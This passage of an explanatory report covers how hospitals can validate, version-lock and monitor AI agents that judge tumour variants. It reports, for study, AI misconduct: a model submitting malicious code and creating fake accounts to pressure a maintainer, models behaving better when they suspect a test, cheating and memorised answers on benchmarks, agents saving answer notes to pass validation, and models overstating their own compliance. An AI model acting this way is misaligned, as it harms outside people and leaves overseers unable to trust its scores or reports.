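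Researchers can detect some of these changes from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that sent short requests to 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. The test identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from seven of the ten suppliers. The researchers had no record of the true changes to compare with. They may also have missed smaller changes, because they flagged only large shifts that stood out from an endpoint's usual variation.

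Many suppliers don't reveal these probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the model's answers. It looks for requests where two tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change can alter which one the model produces, as the load on the server did with Feynman's birthplace. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes a fixed set of prompts for all endpoints, so the user doesn't have to find new ones after each change. The hospital could run either check every morning before analysing patients' samples. An alarm would show that the endpoint had changed, but not whether the change affected verdicts on tumours.

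Suppliers often offer dated versions of a model, each of which is supposed to be a single release. If the hospital requests a dated version, it won't be moved automatically to the next release. The supplier can still change the servers or any hidden instructions, however, and *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), a guide for industrial plants, warns that versioned cloud models may still change without notice.

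Suppliers also retire dated versions, within 12 to 18 months of general release according to *AI Assurance* (2026). *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a cycle of about 12 months that affects every product built on a retired model. On that cycle, the hospital would spend a third of its time revalidating if each replacement took four months to validate.

Many software developers don't prepare for a model's retirement. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications and found that four in five genuine migrations took place after the old model had stopped responding. Late migrations were more common when the supplier gave less notice, and the failures were often quiet. A laboratory can cope with an obvious failure by sending its samples to a specialist, but a quiet failure is more dangerous because, for example, the software might switch to another model and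 continue to issue reports.

### How much behaviour changes between versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou had already found large changes in the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, over a few months. More recent studies show that an average score can hide such changes. Suppose the hospital's old and new models both judge 270 of 300 test variants correctly. The new model may have corrected 15 of the old one's errors and made 15 new ones, perhaps all in the same kind of variant.

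*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) looks for changes in individual answers across successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, by running each of 900 public test questions 50 times on each model. In earlier measurements on models with publicly downloadable weights, a single run missed 42% of the questions on which behaviour had reliably changed.

The same problem would affect the hospital. If both versions get a variant right in 90% of runs, one run of each has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of showing a correct answer turning into a wrong one. Among 300 such variants, the hospital would expect 27 apparent regressions without any real change. If success on one variant really fell from 95% to 60%, one run of each version would show the drop only 38% of the time (0.95 × 0.40). With 20 runs of each, the hospital would expect 19 and 12 correct answers, a gap large enough to investigate. Repeated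 runs add little to an estimate of performance on new tumours, but they are essential for detecting changes in how the agent handles a particular variant.

The result also depends on how strictly testers mark the answers. On an instruction-following test, the latest OpenAI model scored 3.9 percentage points lower than its predecessor under strict marking but only 0.04 points lower under looser marking. A specialist reading the agent's report might not notice such a difference, but a program that requires a fixed format could reject or misread the report. The hospital should therefore test both the format and the verdicts.

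Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, come closer to the hospital's situation because they replaced only the agent's model. They ran 5,760 tests of whether three open-weight models complied with rules in 12 regulated fields. Some replacements changed the agent's behaviour significantly and others did not. The same instructions and memory greatly improved compliance in one model and made almost no difference in the other two. Every model reported that it complied fully with the rules, even though their decisions under pressure differed. The hospital therefore can't rely on a new model's own statement that it will follow the procedure.

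### Small changes with large effects

Recommendation 17 lets a laboratory do less revalidation after a smaller change. This is safe only if a small change has a small effect, or at least an effect that a competent person can trace.

Ordinary software often fails the first of these conditions. In Duke's cisplatin analysis, a shift of one row in a table changed every gene the software selected. Roy and colleagues describe a program that trims 30 letters from the end of each read to remove artificial DNA. If the pipeline runs this program at the wrong point, the program cuts off 30 letters of the patient's own sequence. Lavrichenko and colleagues' units filter out frequent false alarms with a database of earlier results, and must rebuild that database whenever an update significantly affects which variants the pipeline reports.

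But people can usually trace such effects. Baggerly and Coombes undid the one-row shift and matched 41 of the 45 published genes. The other four had not come from the software, and two of them were not on the measuring device that supplied the data. When they ran Duke's program on the cell lines they had identified, it reproduced the published figure exactly. They could do this because the program followed definite steps and gave the same output each time.

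A language model has no equivalent of the misplaced row. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can compare two sets of them and predict which variants the new model will misjudge. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* notes that even tiny changes to a model can dramatically alter its outputs. If the hospital rents the model, it can't inspect the weights at all. No professional can fully understand such a change, so a laboratory can't follow recommendation 17 if it has to judge significance by studying the change itself.

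The laboratory can instead judge significance by measuring the effect, and assume that a new model is a significant change even if the supplier calls it a minor update. A workable scheme for the hospital might be:

| Change | What the hospital knows beforehand | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New version of an aligner | Release notes and often the code | Supplemental validation, as for a pipeline |
| Same weights on a new server | That the weights are identical | Rerun a fixed set of test cases; investigate if verdicts change |
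| Edited instructions | The new wording, but not its effect | Rerun all the test cases |
| New model | Its name and its scores on general tests | Validate the agent again |
| Unexplained change at an endpoint | Only that something changed | Stop reporting and rerun all the test cases; validate again if the supplier can't explain it |

Replacing a model may also require new instructions. *AI Assurance* calls a prompt a "behavioural specification" and warns that another model may interpret the same words differently. It also advises testing each step that uses the model, which in an agent like AVA would mean both the coordinating agent and the sub-agents. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* says testers should avoid judging a new model with a prompt that suits it badly. The hospital has to tune the prompt before validation begins, because tuning is design work.

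The hospital should tune as little as possible. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* recommends small edits tied to an observed failure and advises against rewriting a prompt that works. It also recommends adding new features separately from the model change so that users can measure the features' effect. If the hospital changed the model, the prompt and a filter on the same day, it could not tell which had caused a new error.

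### Self-hosting, notice and regression tests

The hospital can lock a version most firmly by running an open-weight model on its own computers. No supplier can then retire or update the model. The hospital can keep the old version to re-examine a past case, and run it beside the new one for as long as it likes. But it has to pay for the hardware, employ people who can maintain it and choose from models whose weights are public. It also has to find and correct faults that a supplier might have fixed.

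If the hospital rents a model, it can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes. The notice should cover the weights, the serving software and any hidden instructions, since each can alter results. The contract should also guarantee that the old and new versions both run long enough for a full validation. A contract can't prevent an accidental update, and the hospital would still need its own daily check to find out whether the supplier was complying.

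Regression testing means rerunning a fixed set of cases after each change to check that what used to work still does. It measures the effect of a change even when nobody knows the cause, so the hospital needs it under either arrangement. The industrial tutorial recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision and judging an update by its verdicts, not by the similarity of its wording. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes gates that automatically block an update if it breaks a stated rule, pending review by a person. For example, a rule might require the agent always to compare a tumour with the patient's healthy tissue.

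The choice of cases matters more than the software that runs them. All the units in Lavrichenko and colleagues' survey test new releases on samples from earlier patients. The units know that this favours finding known variants over avoiding false ones, so the hospital should include plenty of known artefacts. It must also hold back some cases while it tunes the prompt, because if staff adjust the prompt until the agent passes every case, the score no longer shows how the agent will perform on new ones. A regression suite can't replace full validation of a new model, because it may contain too few cases of some kinds.

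A self-hosted model with a regression suite is probably the best arrangement for an agent that judges only doubtful variants and doesn't need the web. If no open-weight model performs well enough, the hospital could rent a date-stamped version of a vendor's model under a contract that guarantees advance notice and overlap between versions. It would also check the endpoint daily and run the same regression suite.

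### The cost of staying locked

A locked agent keeps its faults and doesn't benefit from newer models. Suppose the hospital's agent judges 2,000 doubtful variants a year and gets 5% of them wrong. A new model would get 3% wrong, but validating it takes four months. The current agent judges about 667 variants in that time, so the delay results in about 13 avoidable errors. If the new model instead got 10% wrong and the hospital adopted it untested, it would add about 33 errors over the same four months.

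If these were the only two possibilities, adopting the new model untested would lead to fewer errors on average whenever the chance of getting the worse one was below about 29%, so locking is not always the safer choice. But the calculation assumes somebody notices the worse model after four months. Without a validation or a regression test, the errors could continue much longer, and they might all affect patients with one kind of variant. The hospital has good reason to prepare its test cases in advance, because every month saved on validation avoids about three errors if the new model is better.

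Some faults can't wait for a scheduled release. If the hospital discovers that its locked agent misjudges variants near repetitive DNA, it can immediately send those variants to specialists and let the agent continue with the rest. It can then correct the fault, rerun the regression suite and do whatever supplemental validation the molecular professional considers necessary. The hospital also has to keep its copy of each reference database current. It could replace the copy every month and rerun the suite each time, so that every report refers to a version the laboratory has tested.

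## Self-modification and approval of changes in advance

Some agents change themselves between cases, so locking the model, tools and databases does not always lock the agent. A note the agent saves on Monday may change its assessment of a variant on Tuesday. Laboratories have good reason to want this, since an agent that saves specialists' corrections should repeat fewer mistakes. But each change also makes the agent different from the version the laboratory validated. FDA addresses a similar problem by letting device makers get specified future changes authorised before making them.

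### Five grades of self-modification

| Grade | Example | Cases it can affect | Does the validated system still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | "Melanin caused false variants in this skin sample" | Those for which the agent retrieves the note | Yes, on runs that retrieve no new notes |
| A growing library of scripts | The agent keeps a script that looks for misplaced reads | Those for which it picks the script | In part: the old scripts are unchanged, but the agent has more to choose from |
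| Rewritten instructions | "Reject variants that appear on only one DNA strand" | All | No |
| Edited code | The agent changes how a program counts reads | All that use the program | No, though staff can compare the old and new code line by line |
| Updated weights | The agent retrains its model on specialists' verdicts | All | No, and nobody can trace the effects |

When an agent saves notes, the laboratory needs a good run record to tell whether a run used the version it tested. If the record shows that no new note reached the model, the run used the tested version. Such runs become rarer as the agent saves more notes.

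The grades show how hard a change is to inspect and confine, not how much harm it can do. A note that recommends a 10% cutoff for old paraffin samples could hide every mutation with a VAF of 8% in those samples, just as an edit to the code would. A small update to the weights might not change any verdict. The hospital therefore can't exempt notes from testing just because they seem mild.

### Two agents that keep what they learn

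*PRAXIS* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 13 biomedical agents for fields such as drug discovery and gene editing. The agents' long-term memory holds 278 cases, 110 negative cases (records of failed approaches), 156 rules and 150 skills (executable workflows). For each task, an agent retrieves relevant items from this memory, plans the analysis, runs the tools and has software check the results. If the results pass, the agent can save a new case, add evidence for a rule or improve a skill. If the task fails, it saves a negative case. A pattern becomes a rule only after it recurs in several cases. The weights never change, but PRAXIS covers the first three grades because its rules work much like instructions.

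To find out what errors might enter the memory, Ma and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 write case records in five fields without access to any database. Of the 30 drug records, 13 contained a wrong identifier, such as a database number for a different form of the molecule. Three of the ten records on cryo-electron microscopy also had errors, but the 30 records from the other three fields had none. The checking software repaired all 13 drug records. In a spot check, 12 of the repairs were acceptable and the other was passed to a person. Without this software, a third of the drug cases would have carried a wrong or doubtful molecule into later work.

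A memory is useful only if the agent can find the right item in it. In a test with 110 cases, the researchers held out one case at a time and searched for related ones. Their best method placed 68.3% of the related cases in its top ten results, compared with 64.6% for an ordinary keyword search and 36.0% for a simple combination of three kinds of search. The test counted any case from the same field as related. This is a lenient standard, because a hospital would need the agent to find the right precedent, not just another tumour case. Ma and colleagues also report that learning from cases improved the agents' choice of methods. A laboratory would also want to know whether performance keeps rising as the memory grows.

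Bioinfoysis modifies itself less. When a run ends, it stores selected conclusions, references to the evidence and files, and later runs can retrieve them. On a set of questions about biological databases, the system raised the average accuracy of four language models from 3.13% to 31.25%, according to the abstract of the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, or to 27.60%, according to its introduction. Either gain is large, but it comes from the whole system, including its planning and tools, so it doesn't show how much this memory contributed.

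Both systems check results before storing them, but a wrong verdict can pass such checks. If the hospital's agent accepted an artefact as real and saved it as a precedent, it would be more likely to accept similar artefacts later. The hospital should therefore store only specialist-confirmed verdicts in the agent's memory. Specialists also need to review a random sample of the variants that the agent rejects. Otherwise, nobody would notice any real mutations among them, and the agent would never learn from those errors.

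### FDA's predetermined change control plan

Device makers must normally file a new submission with FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, creates an exception for makers that submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without another submission.

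FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but not binding, gives advice on writing such a plan. The guidance covers all three main routes to market, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). FDA had issued an earlier final version in December 2024. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the August 2025 update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy.

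The table applies the plan's three parts to a company that sells hospitals an agent for doubtful variants and wants to retrain its model.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen and whether software makes it automatically | "Every six months, retrain the model on newly reviewed variants so that it accepts fewer artefacts" |
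| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and install each change | Separate training and test variants, pass marks set in advance, and a notice to hospitals |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | The risk that a model trained to reject artefacts also rejects real mutations |

The FDA wants the maker to test each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. If the new version misses a pass mark because of the change itself, the maker must record the failure and must not install that version. If the maker departs from its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" and therefore illegal to sell.

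Some makers already have authorised plans. DeciBio's *AI / Machine Learning* (2025) reports that FDA authorised one with ArteraAI Prostate, software that predicts long-term outcomes for men with prostate cancer. Other countries may follow, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (August 2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans.

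The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, including continuous learning, but it commits FDA only to considering them. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what an automatic update may do, and recommends that they discuss such updates with FDA before they apply. FDA hasn't settled how it will treat agents built on language models. In a discussion paper published in August, it asked how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them once they are on sale (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators were still working on the question in October. The same question came up about adaptive models at EMA's workshop on medicine manufacturing.

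A hospital that builds an agent for its own laboratory tests has no device marketing submission to attach a plan to, but it can still use the plan's three parts as a template when it decides how much revalidation each change needs.

### Describing a change before anyone knows what it is

FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. Some self-modifications meet this standard easily. For example, the plan might allow the agent to recalculate its VAF cutoff from reviewed variants, as long as the cutoff stays between 5% and 9%. Staff can test the agent at both ends of the range and at points in between.

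The description "The agent will write scripts that help it recognise artefacts" does not meet the standard, because nobody can choose the right test for a script without knowing what it does. The maker could reply that retraining is equally unpredictable, because nobody knows in advance which weights will change. FDA still accepts retraining because the maker specifies the data, the method and the required performance. The maker could similarly specify limits on the scripts. For example, a script might be allowed to read the sequencing data at one position and return one number, but not to alter a filter, a cutoff or another script.

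This is a reasonable reply, but it has the odd result that updated weights, the strongest grade of self-modification, fit the plan better than free-form notes do. The plan can describe how the weights are retrained because a person has fixed that procedure, but there is no fixed procedure to describe when an agent can write any notes at all.

Limits also don't rule out unexpected effects. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it under an authorised plan and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker must make a new submission before claiming this ability. The hospital's agent might similarly start to infer from a tumour's reads that a mutation is inherited, which has consequences for the patient's relatives. An agent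 that chooses its own changes will probably produce more such surprises than one that follows a retraining schedule.

FDA allows a plan to include changes made at individual hospitals if the plan describes the conditions that call for them. But if 50 hospitals each have an agent that learns from that hospital's patients, the agents will soon differ, and the company's original test results won't describe any of them precisely. The legal status of such products is also uncertain. The FDA Group reports on a petition asking FDA whether a model sold for hospitals to fine-tune on their own data is a finished device, a component or neither.

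### How acceptable updates add up

A device can slowly get worse even if its maker follows a specific plan exactly. Drug regulators call this kind of decline bio-creep. They often approve a new drug if a trial shows that it is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the last, the small losses accumulate.

Suppose the hospital accepts any update that is at most ε less accurate than the version before it. If q₀ is the accuracy of the original version and qₙ is the accuracy after n updates, the rule guarantees only that:

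qₙ ≥ q₀ − nε

With ε at one percentage point, ten updates can lower an agent's score from 95% to 85%, even if every update meets the rule and every test gives a correct result.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied a stricter rule. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. An update had to be better on at least one of these and no more than five points worse on the other. This rule doesn't prevent bio-creep either. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next does the reverse. Each update is acceptable under the rule, but together they lower both figures by 1.25 points.

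Tests also make mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of tests. Suppose an agent proposes 20 harmful updates, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an independent test. The chance that the laboratory rejects all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that it approves at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Drug companies rarely propose 20 new versions of a drug, but an agent that updates itself every night would reach 20 within three weeks.

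### Comparing remedies for bio-creep

One remedy is to compare every update with the original version. The allowed losses then can't accumulate, because the lower limit is always q₀ − ε. But an agent that has improved from 80% to 95% could still pass after falling back to 79%.

Feng and colleagues therefore compared each update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. They also limited the total error. The simplest way is to divide a fixed allowance among the tests. If 20 tests share a 5% allowance equally, each may have only a 0.25% chance of approving a harmful update. To show 95% reliability with no failures, the hospital would then need 117 cases per update instead of 59.

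If an allowance for bad approvals has to last forever, it soon becomes too small for any update to be approved. The allowance therefore covered a moving window, with the expected number of bad approvals capped at 0.2 in any 15 rounds. In a more flexible version, a developer could regain some of the allowance by proving that an update was better than earlier versions.

They tried these policies in simulations, repeating each 50 times. In the first, every proposed update was slightly worse overall. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. In the third, the developer retrained a simple model on a growing set of patients.

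| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, worsening updates | Final sensitivity, rising and falling updates | Average sensitivity, retraining on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not shown, since the model becomes useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
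| Compare with all approved versions and limit total error | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The policy of comparing each update with the latest version lost more than seven points in the first simulation, after about nine approved updates. Comparing with the original version prevented that loss but did badly in the second simulation, approving about 42 updates, many of them worse than the version they replaced. Only the policy that limited total error did well in both. It was slower to approve good updates in the third simulation, though its final sensitivity of 95.2% nearly matched the 95.8% from approving everything. Never updating did poorly in that simulation, but this is weak evidence about a hospital's agent because the original model had learned from only 20 patients.

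These results assume that the patients stay broadly the same. In another simulation, which of two versions was better kept changing over time, so a bad update could look good when tested. The error-limiting policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the version that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier guarantee holds only when the data keep the same distribution, and develops approval methods for data that shift. The data might shift when a hospital buys a new sequencing machine or starts to accept samples from another clinic.

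Feng and colleagues acknowledge that, even with stable patients, their error-limiting policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### Reused tests and answers saved as notes

The calculation for 20 updates assumes that each test is independent, which isn't true if the laboratory uses the same cases every time. Suppose the agent produces 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and the laboratory tests them on the same 100 variants. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 95% by luck. If the laboratory picks that version and reports its score, it will overstate the version's accuracy by about five percentage points.

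The problem is worse if the agent sees its results, because it could save a note with the right answers for the variants it got wrong. It would then get a perfect score on the test without having improved on new patients. This could happen without any intention to cheat, since a design that keeps whatever changes raise the score will keep that note. Feng and colleagues warn that bio-creep is a particular risk when developers can adapt their proposals to earlier results, and here the agent is the developer.

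FDA expects makers to sequester test data, so that nobody developing the model has access to them, and asks what safeguards apply if a maker uses the same data more than once. For an agent, this means storing the test cases where its tools can't reach them and returning only a pass or fail, because the agent would learn from a list of errors which answers to memorise. The safest course is to use each case in only one acceptance test, after which the agent may learn from it.

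### Batch promotion for the hospital's agent

The hospital could combine these ideas in the following procedure:

1. The agent in clinical use can read its memory but can't write to it.
2. A separate copy does the learning. It receives variants after specialists have ruled on them, and may save notes, write scripts and revise its instructions.
3. Every six months, staff freeze the learning copy, read through its changes and remove any that they can't explain or that identify a patient.
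4. They test this candidate on 250 real mutations and 250 artefacts from recent patients, none of which the learning copy has seen. It fails if it gets more than five wrong in either group.
5. They run all earlier approved versions on the same cases and reject the candidate if it is clearly worse than any of them.
6. If it passes, the candidate replaces the agent in clinical use under a new version number, and the hospital keeps a complete copy of the old version.

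With a limit of five errors, a candidate that correctly classifies 99% of both mutations and artefacts has a 92% chance of passing step 4. One that correctly classifies only 95% of mutations has at most a 1.3% chance. The hospital would test 20 candidates over ten years. Even if all of them were that poor, the chance of approving at least one would be 23%, compared with 64% if each test had a 5% chance of approving a poor candidate.

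Test cases take a lot of specialists' time because specialists have to judge them. If the agent handles 2,000 doubtful variants a year and is promoted every six months, specialists would have to rule on at least half of the 1,000 variants in each period to supply 500 test cases. The hospital would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save. With one promotion a year, specialists would have to rule on only a quarter of the variants, but the agent would learn more slowly.

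If staff discover a problem after a promotion, such as a sudden rise in the share of variants that the agent accepts, they should restore the whole earlier version. Deleting only the suspect note isn't enough, because the agent may have written other notes or scripts that rely on it. Restoring the old version doesn't correct reports already sent, so the laboratory also has to find every patient whose sample the faulty version analysed and run the doubtful variants again. FDA similarly asks device makers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data after an update and tell users about clinically important differences.

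Some changes could take effect without a six-month wait. If the agent may set its VAF cutoff only to 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%, the laboratory can test all five settings in advance and let the agent switch among them. Strictly speaking, the agent is then choosing among five locked versions.

The procedure makes self-modification manageable by keeping it out of clinical use. Between promotions, the agent that reads patients' tumours is as locked as a pipeline, while the learning copy develops changes that the laboratory reviews twice a year. The hospital gives up immediate learning, the main attraction of a self-modifying agent. A mistake that a specialist corrects in January may recur until July unless staff send that kind of variant to a specialist in the meantime.

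## Reference samples, blind testing and agents that recognise a test

To score its agent, the hospital needs samples with known answers. Laboratories get these answers from shared reference materials, a second method of measurement and simulated data. They also join proficiency testing programmes, which regularly send them samples without the answers.

A good score on reference samples is informative only if the system hasn't already seen the answers and analyses the samples as it would a patient's. A conventional pipeline can't detect a test, although its developers may have tuned it on a well-known sample. A language model may have had the answers in its training data or may find them on the web, and it may detect signs that it is being tested.

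### Where trusted answers come from

The best-known reference materials for DNA sequencing come from Genome in a Bottle, a consortium hosted by NIST that characterises a set of human genomes in detail. A laboratory buys DNA from one of these genomes, sequences it, runs its pipeline and compares its list of variants with the published list. Many laboratories use HG002, the genome of a man whose parents' genomes are also in the set. The Pathologist's *A Closer Look at the Complete Genome* (2026) reports that researchers have now assembled nearly all of HG002's DNA, so laboratories can also check their results on the sex chromosomes and in complex regions that were hard to assess before.

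An inherited variant appears in either about half or all of a person's reads, but the hospital's agent judges variants with a VAF of 5–10%. Roy and colleagues allow a laboratory to imitate these low values by dilution. If HG002 inherited a variant from one parent, and 16% of the DNA comes from him and the rest from someone who lacks that variant, it will appear in about 0.16 × 0.5 = 8% of the reads. A clean mixture doesn't reproduce the damage that paraffin storage does to DNA, however. NIST has also published a benchmark of HG002's mosaic variants, which only some of his cells carry, and has started a cancer project.

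Reference materials can also be too easy. *Report of the fourth conference on next-generation sequencing* describes this problem in tests for viruses that contaminate biological medicines. The World Health Organization's reference viruses closely match entries in the databases, so software finds them easily, which could give laboratories "a false sense of assurance". One group made the test harder by heavily mutating the viruses' sequences and removing the originals from the database.

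A laboratory can confirm variants in its own patients' samples by a second method. Roy and colleagues require this for a representative set of variants. Laboratories often use Sanger sequencing, an older technique that depends less on complex software. The two methods fail for different reasons, so they are unlikely to show the same artefact. But Sanger sequencing usually misses variants below a VAF of about 15–20%, so the hospital would need a more sensitive method, such as digital PCR, which counts mutated and normal copies of one chosen stretch of DNA.

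Simulated data can fill some of the remaining gaps. Duncavage and Zook (2021), in *Recommendations for the Use of In silico Approaches for Next Generation Sequencing*, describe wholly artificial reads and real files with inserted variants. A laboratory can use either to create rare deletions or mutations with a low VAF without sequencing more patients. Under the AMP/CAP guideline, such data may supplement human samples but may not replace them in end-to-end validation. This is sensible because simulated reads never pass through tissue storage, DNA extraction or a sequencing machine. Similarly, for tests that search a sample for any pathogen, *When tests don’t fit the rules* suggests using simulation to cover organisms beyond those tested physically, but still calls for validation of the whole workflow.

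The designer of a simulation knows which mutations were planted, but the data may not be enough to reveal them. If a mutation is planted with a VAF of 5% at a depth of 200, about ten reads should carry it, but roughly 1% of the time three or fewer will. An agent that rejects the mutation when so few reads carry it may be reasoning well. *GeneBench-Pro*, which OpenAI built entirely from simulated data, therefore grades agents on what they can recover from the files, not on the hidden settings that generated them.

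### Proficiency testing

In fields such as chemistry and virology, an approved proficiency testing programme must send each laboratory at least five samples at least three times a year, according to the eCFR. A cholesterol result passes if it is within 10% of the target, so a target of 200 mg/dL allows anything from 180 to 220. For answers such as "parasite present", the programme compares each response with the answer given by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants.

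The scoring also penalises false findings. If a sample contains one parasite and the laboratory reports it along with another that isn't there, the score is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The same formula would suit lists of mutations. An agent that found nine of a tumour's ten mutations and reported two artefacts would score 9/(10 + 2), or 75%.

CLIA doesn't list tumour sequencing among the tests with a compulsory programme, but 42 CFR 493.1236 requires a laboratory to check the accuracy of unlisted tests at least twice a year. Fifteen samples a year are too few to measure an agent's error rate precisely, but they can expose a serious failure that the laboratory's own staff missed.

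Under the rule reproduced in *Proficiency Testing Attestation*, the laboratory must test these samples as it tests patients' specimens, with the regular workload, the usual staff and the usual methods. New York State's Wadsworth Center adds that staff must test them the same number of times as patients' specimens. If the hospital takes a majority vote of five runs for each patient, it can't take a vote of 20 for a proficiency sample. The analyst and the laboratory director sign a statement that they followed the rule, and the laboratory must keep the statement for at least two years, according to *Condition*, FindLaw's copy of the regulation.

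A hospital can apply much of this to an agent by using the same version, instructions, tools and form of request for both kinds of sample. But the director signs only for how people handled the sample, and can't guarantee that the model reasoned about it in the usual way.

### Answers the agent may already know

Developers can use public reference data for training as well as for testing. Sentieon's *2026Q2 Update Datasheet* (2026) describes a variant-detection program that the company trained on two versions of the Genome in a Bottle answers, and gives the program's error counts for the HG002 sample against the newer version. Such counts predict performance on patients only if the developer left the scoring data out of training.

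A language model is unlikely to have memorised the millions of variants in HG002, though it may remember some well-known ones. Web access is a more obvious risk, because an agent could download the whole answer file. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents internet access for ten tasks, one of which uses a Genome in a Bottle sample with public answers.

In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) blocked network access and kept 94 of their 97 tasks private, but still found agents writing whole answers from memory instead of analysing the data. Of the failures they could group by cause, this accounted for half of Grok 4.3's and at most 7% of any other model's. The analysis covered only failed attempts, so the figures exclude any correct answers that came from memory.

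Another precaution is to use cases that are newer than the model's training data. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* describes how the developers of the ClinGeX agent did this with their 223 cases. They also searched the run records for signs that an agent had looked up the source databases, and found none. But even if a patient's sample is only a week old, a model may already know what the mutation in it means, because thousands of papers discuss the most common cancer mutations. Such knowledge is less useful for doubtful variants, because the same letter change may be a real mutation in one tumour and an artefact in another.

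An agent may score lower on newer cases because it had seen the answers to the older ones (contamination), but also for other reasons, such as the newer cases being harder. *AssayBench* (2026), which tests how well models rank genes for laboratory experiments, compares an earlier test set with the latest one. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell 29%, from 0.157 to 0.111, and GPT-5.4's fell 33%. The latest set was probably harder, because the score of a simple method based on how often each gene appears in earlier results also fell 33%. The hospital should likewise run its old pipeline on both old and new samples before blaming a fall in the agent's score on contamination.

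The hospital can also test whether the agent has memorised a reference sample by asking it to judge 100 variants from the sample without the reads. If half are artefacts, guessing would get about 50 right, and a score of 65 or more would occur by luck about twice in 1,000 attempts. A high score wouldn't prove contamination, since some positions in the genome mutate often and a model may have learned this legitimately. A stricter test is to delete a known variant from HG002's reads and check whether the agent still reports it, which would show that it is not relying on the data.

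### Test recognition and cheating

Evidence that models notice tests comes mostly from safety research. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), adds that the test ran with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off.

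The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate doesn't show whether they are safer or only behave better when they suspect a test.

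In safety tests run by the security startup Gray Swan, some agents cheated far more often than others (Gray Swan, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, December 2026). Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

None of this work involved tumour samples, so it doesn't show that an agent would judge a patient's variant less carefully than a test variant. The cheating rates may also be quite different for laboratory tasks. But they show that the choice of model matters, and they help estimate how far cheating could distort a score. An agent that cheats in 4.1% of cases can gain at most 4.1 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 90% could look like 94.1%. At a cheating rate of 50%, the score would be almost meaningless. Cheating makes the agent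 look better than it will be in use, because a new patient's sample has no answer key to find.

Shaked and Nagisetty saw a milder form of cheating in their own tests. In one version, they told agents when an answer was wrong and let them try again. On questions with a fixed list of options, agents tended to guess until they found the right one. This is another reason for the hospital to return only a pass or fail from a validation run.

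Human analysts also know when they are being tested, because proficiency samples often arrive on a known date from a known sender, and they may take extra care with those samples. The equal-treatment rule limits this by forbidding extra repeats and requiring signatures from people who can lose their jobs over a false statement. An analyst who takes extra care still doesn't know the answer, so the result at least shows what that person can do. An agent may remember the answer or find it, so the difference between its test and routine work could be larger. An agent's assurance that it treats all samples alike is also weak evidence, since Claude Mythos 5 often said in the institute's test that attacking would be harmful, yet attacked anyway.

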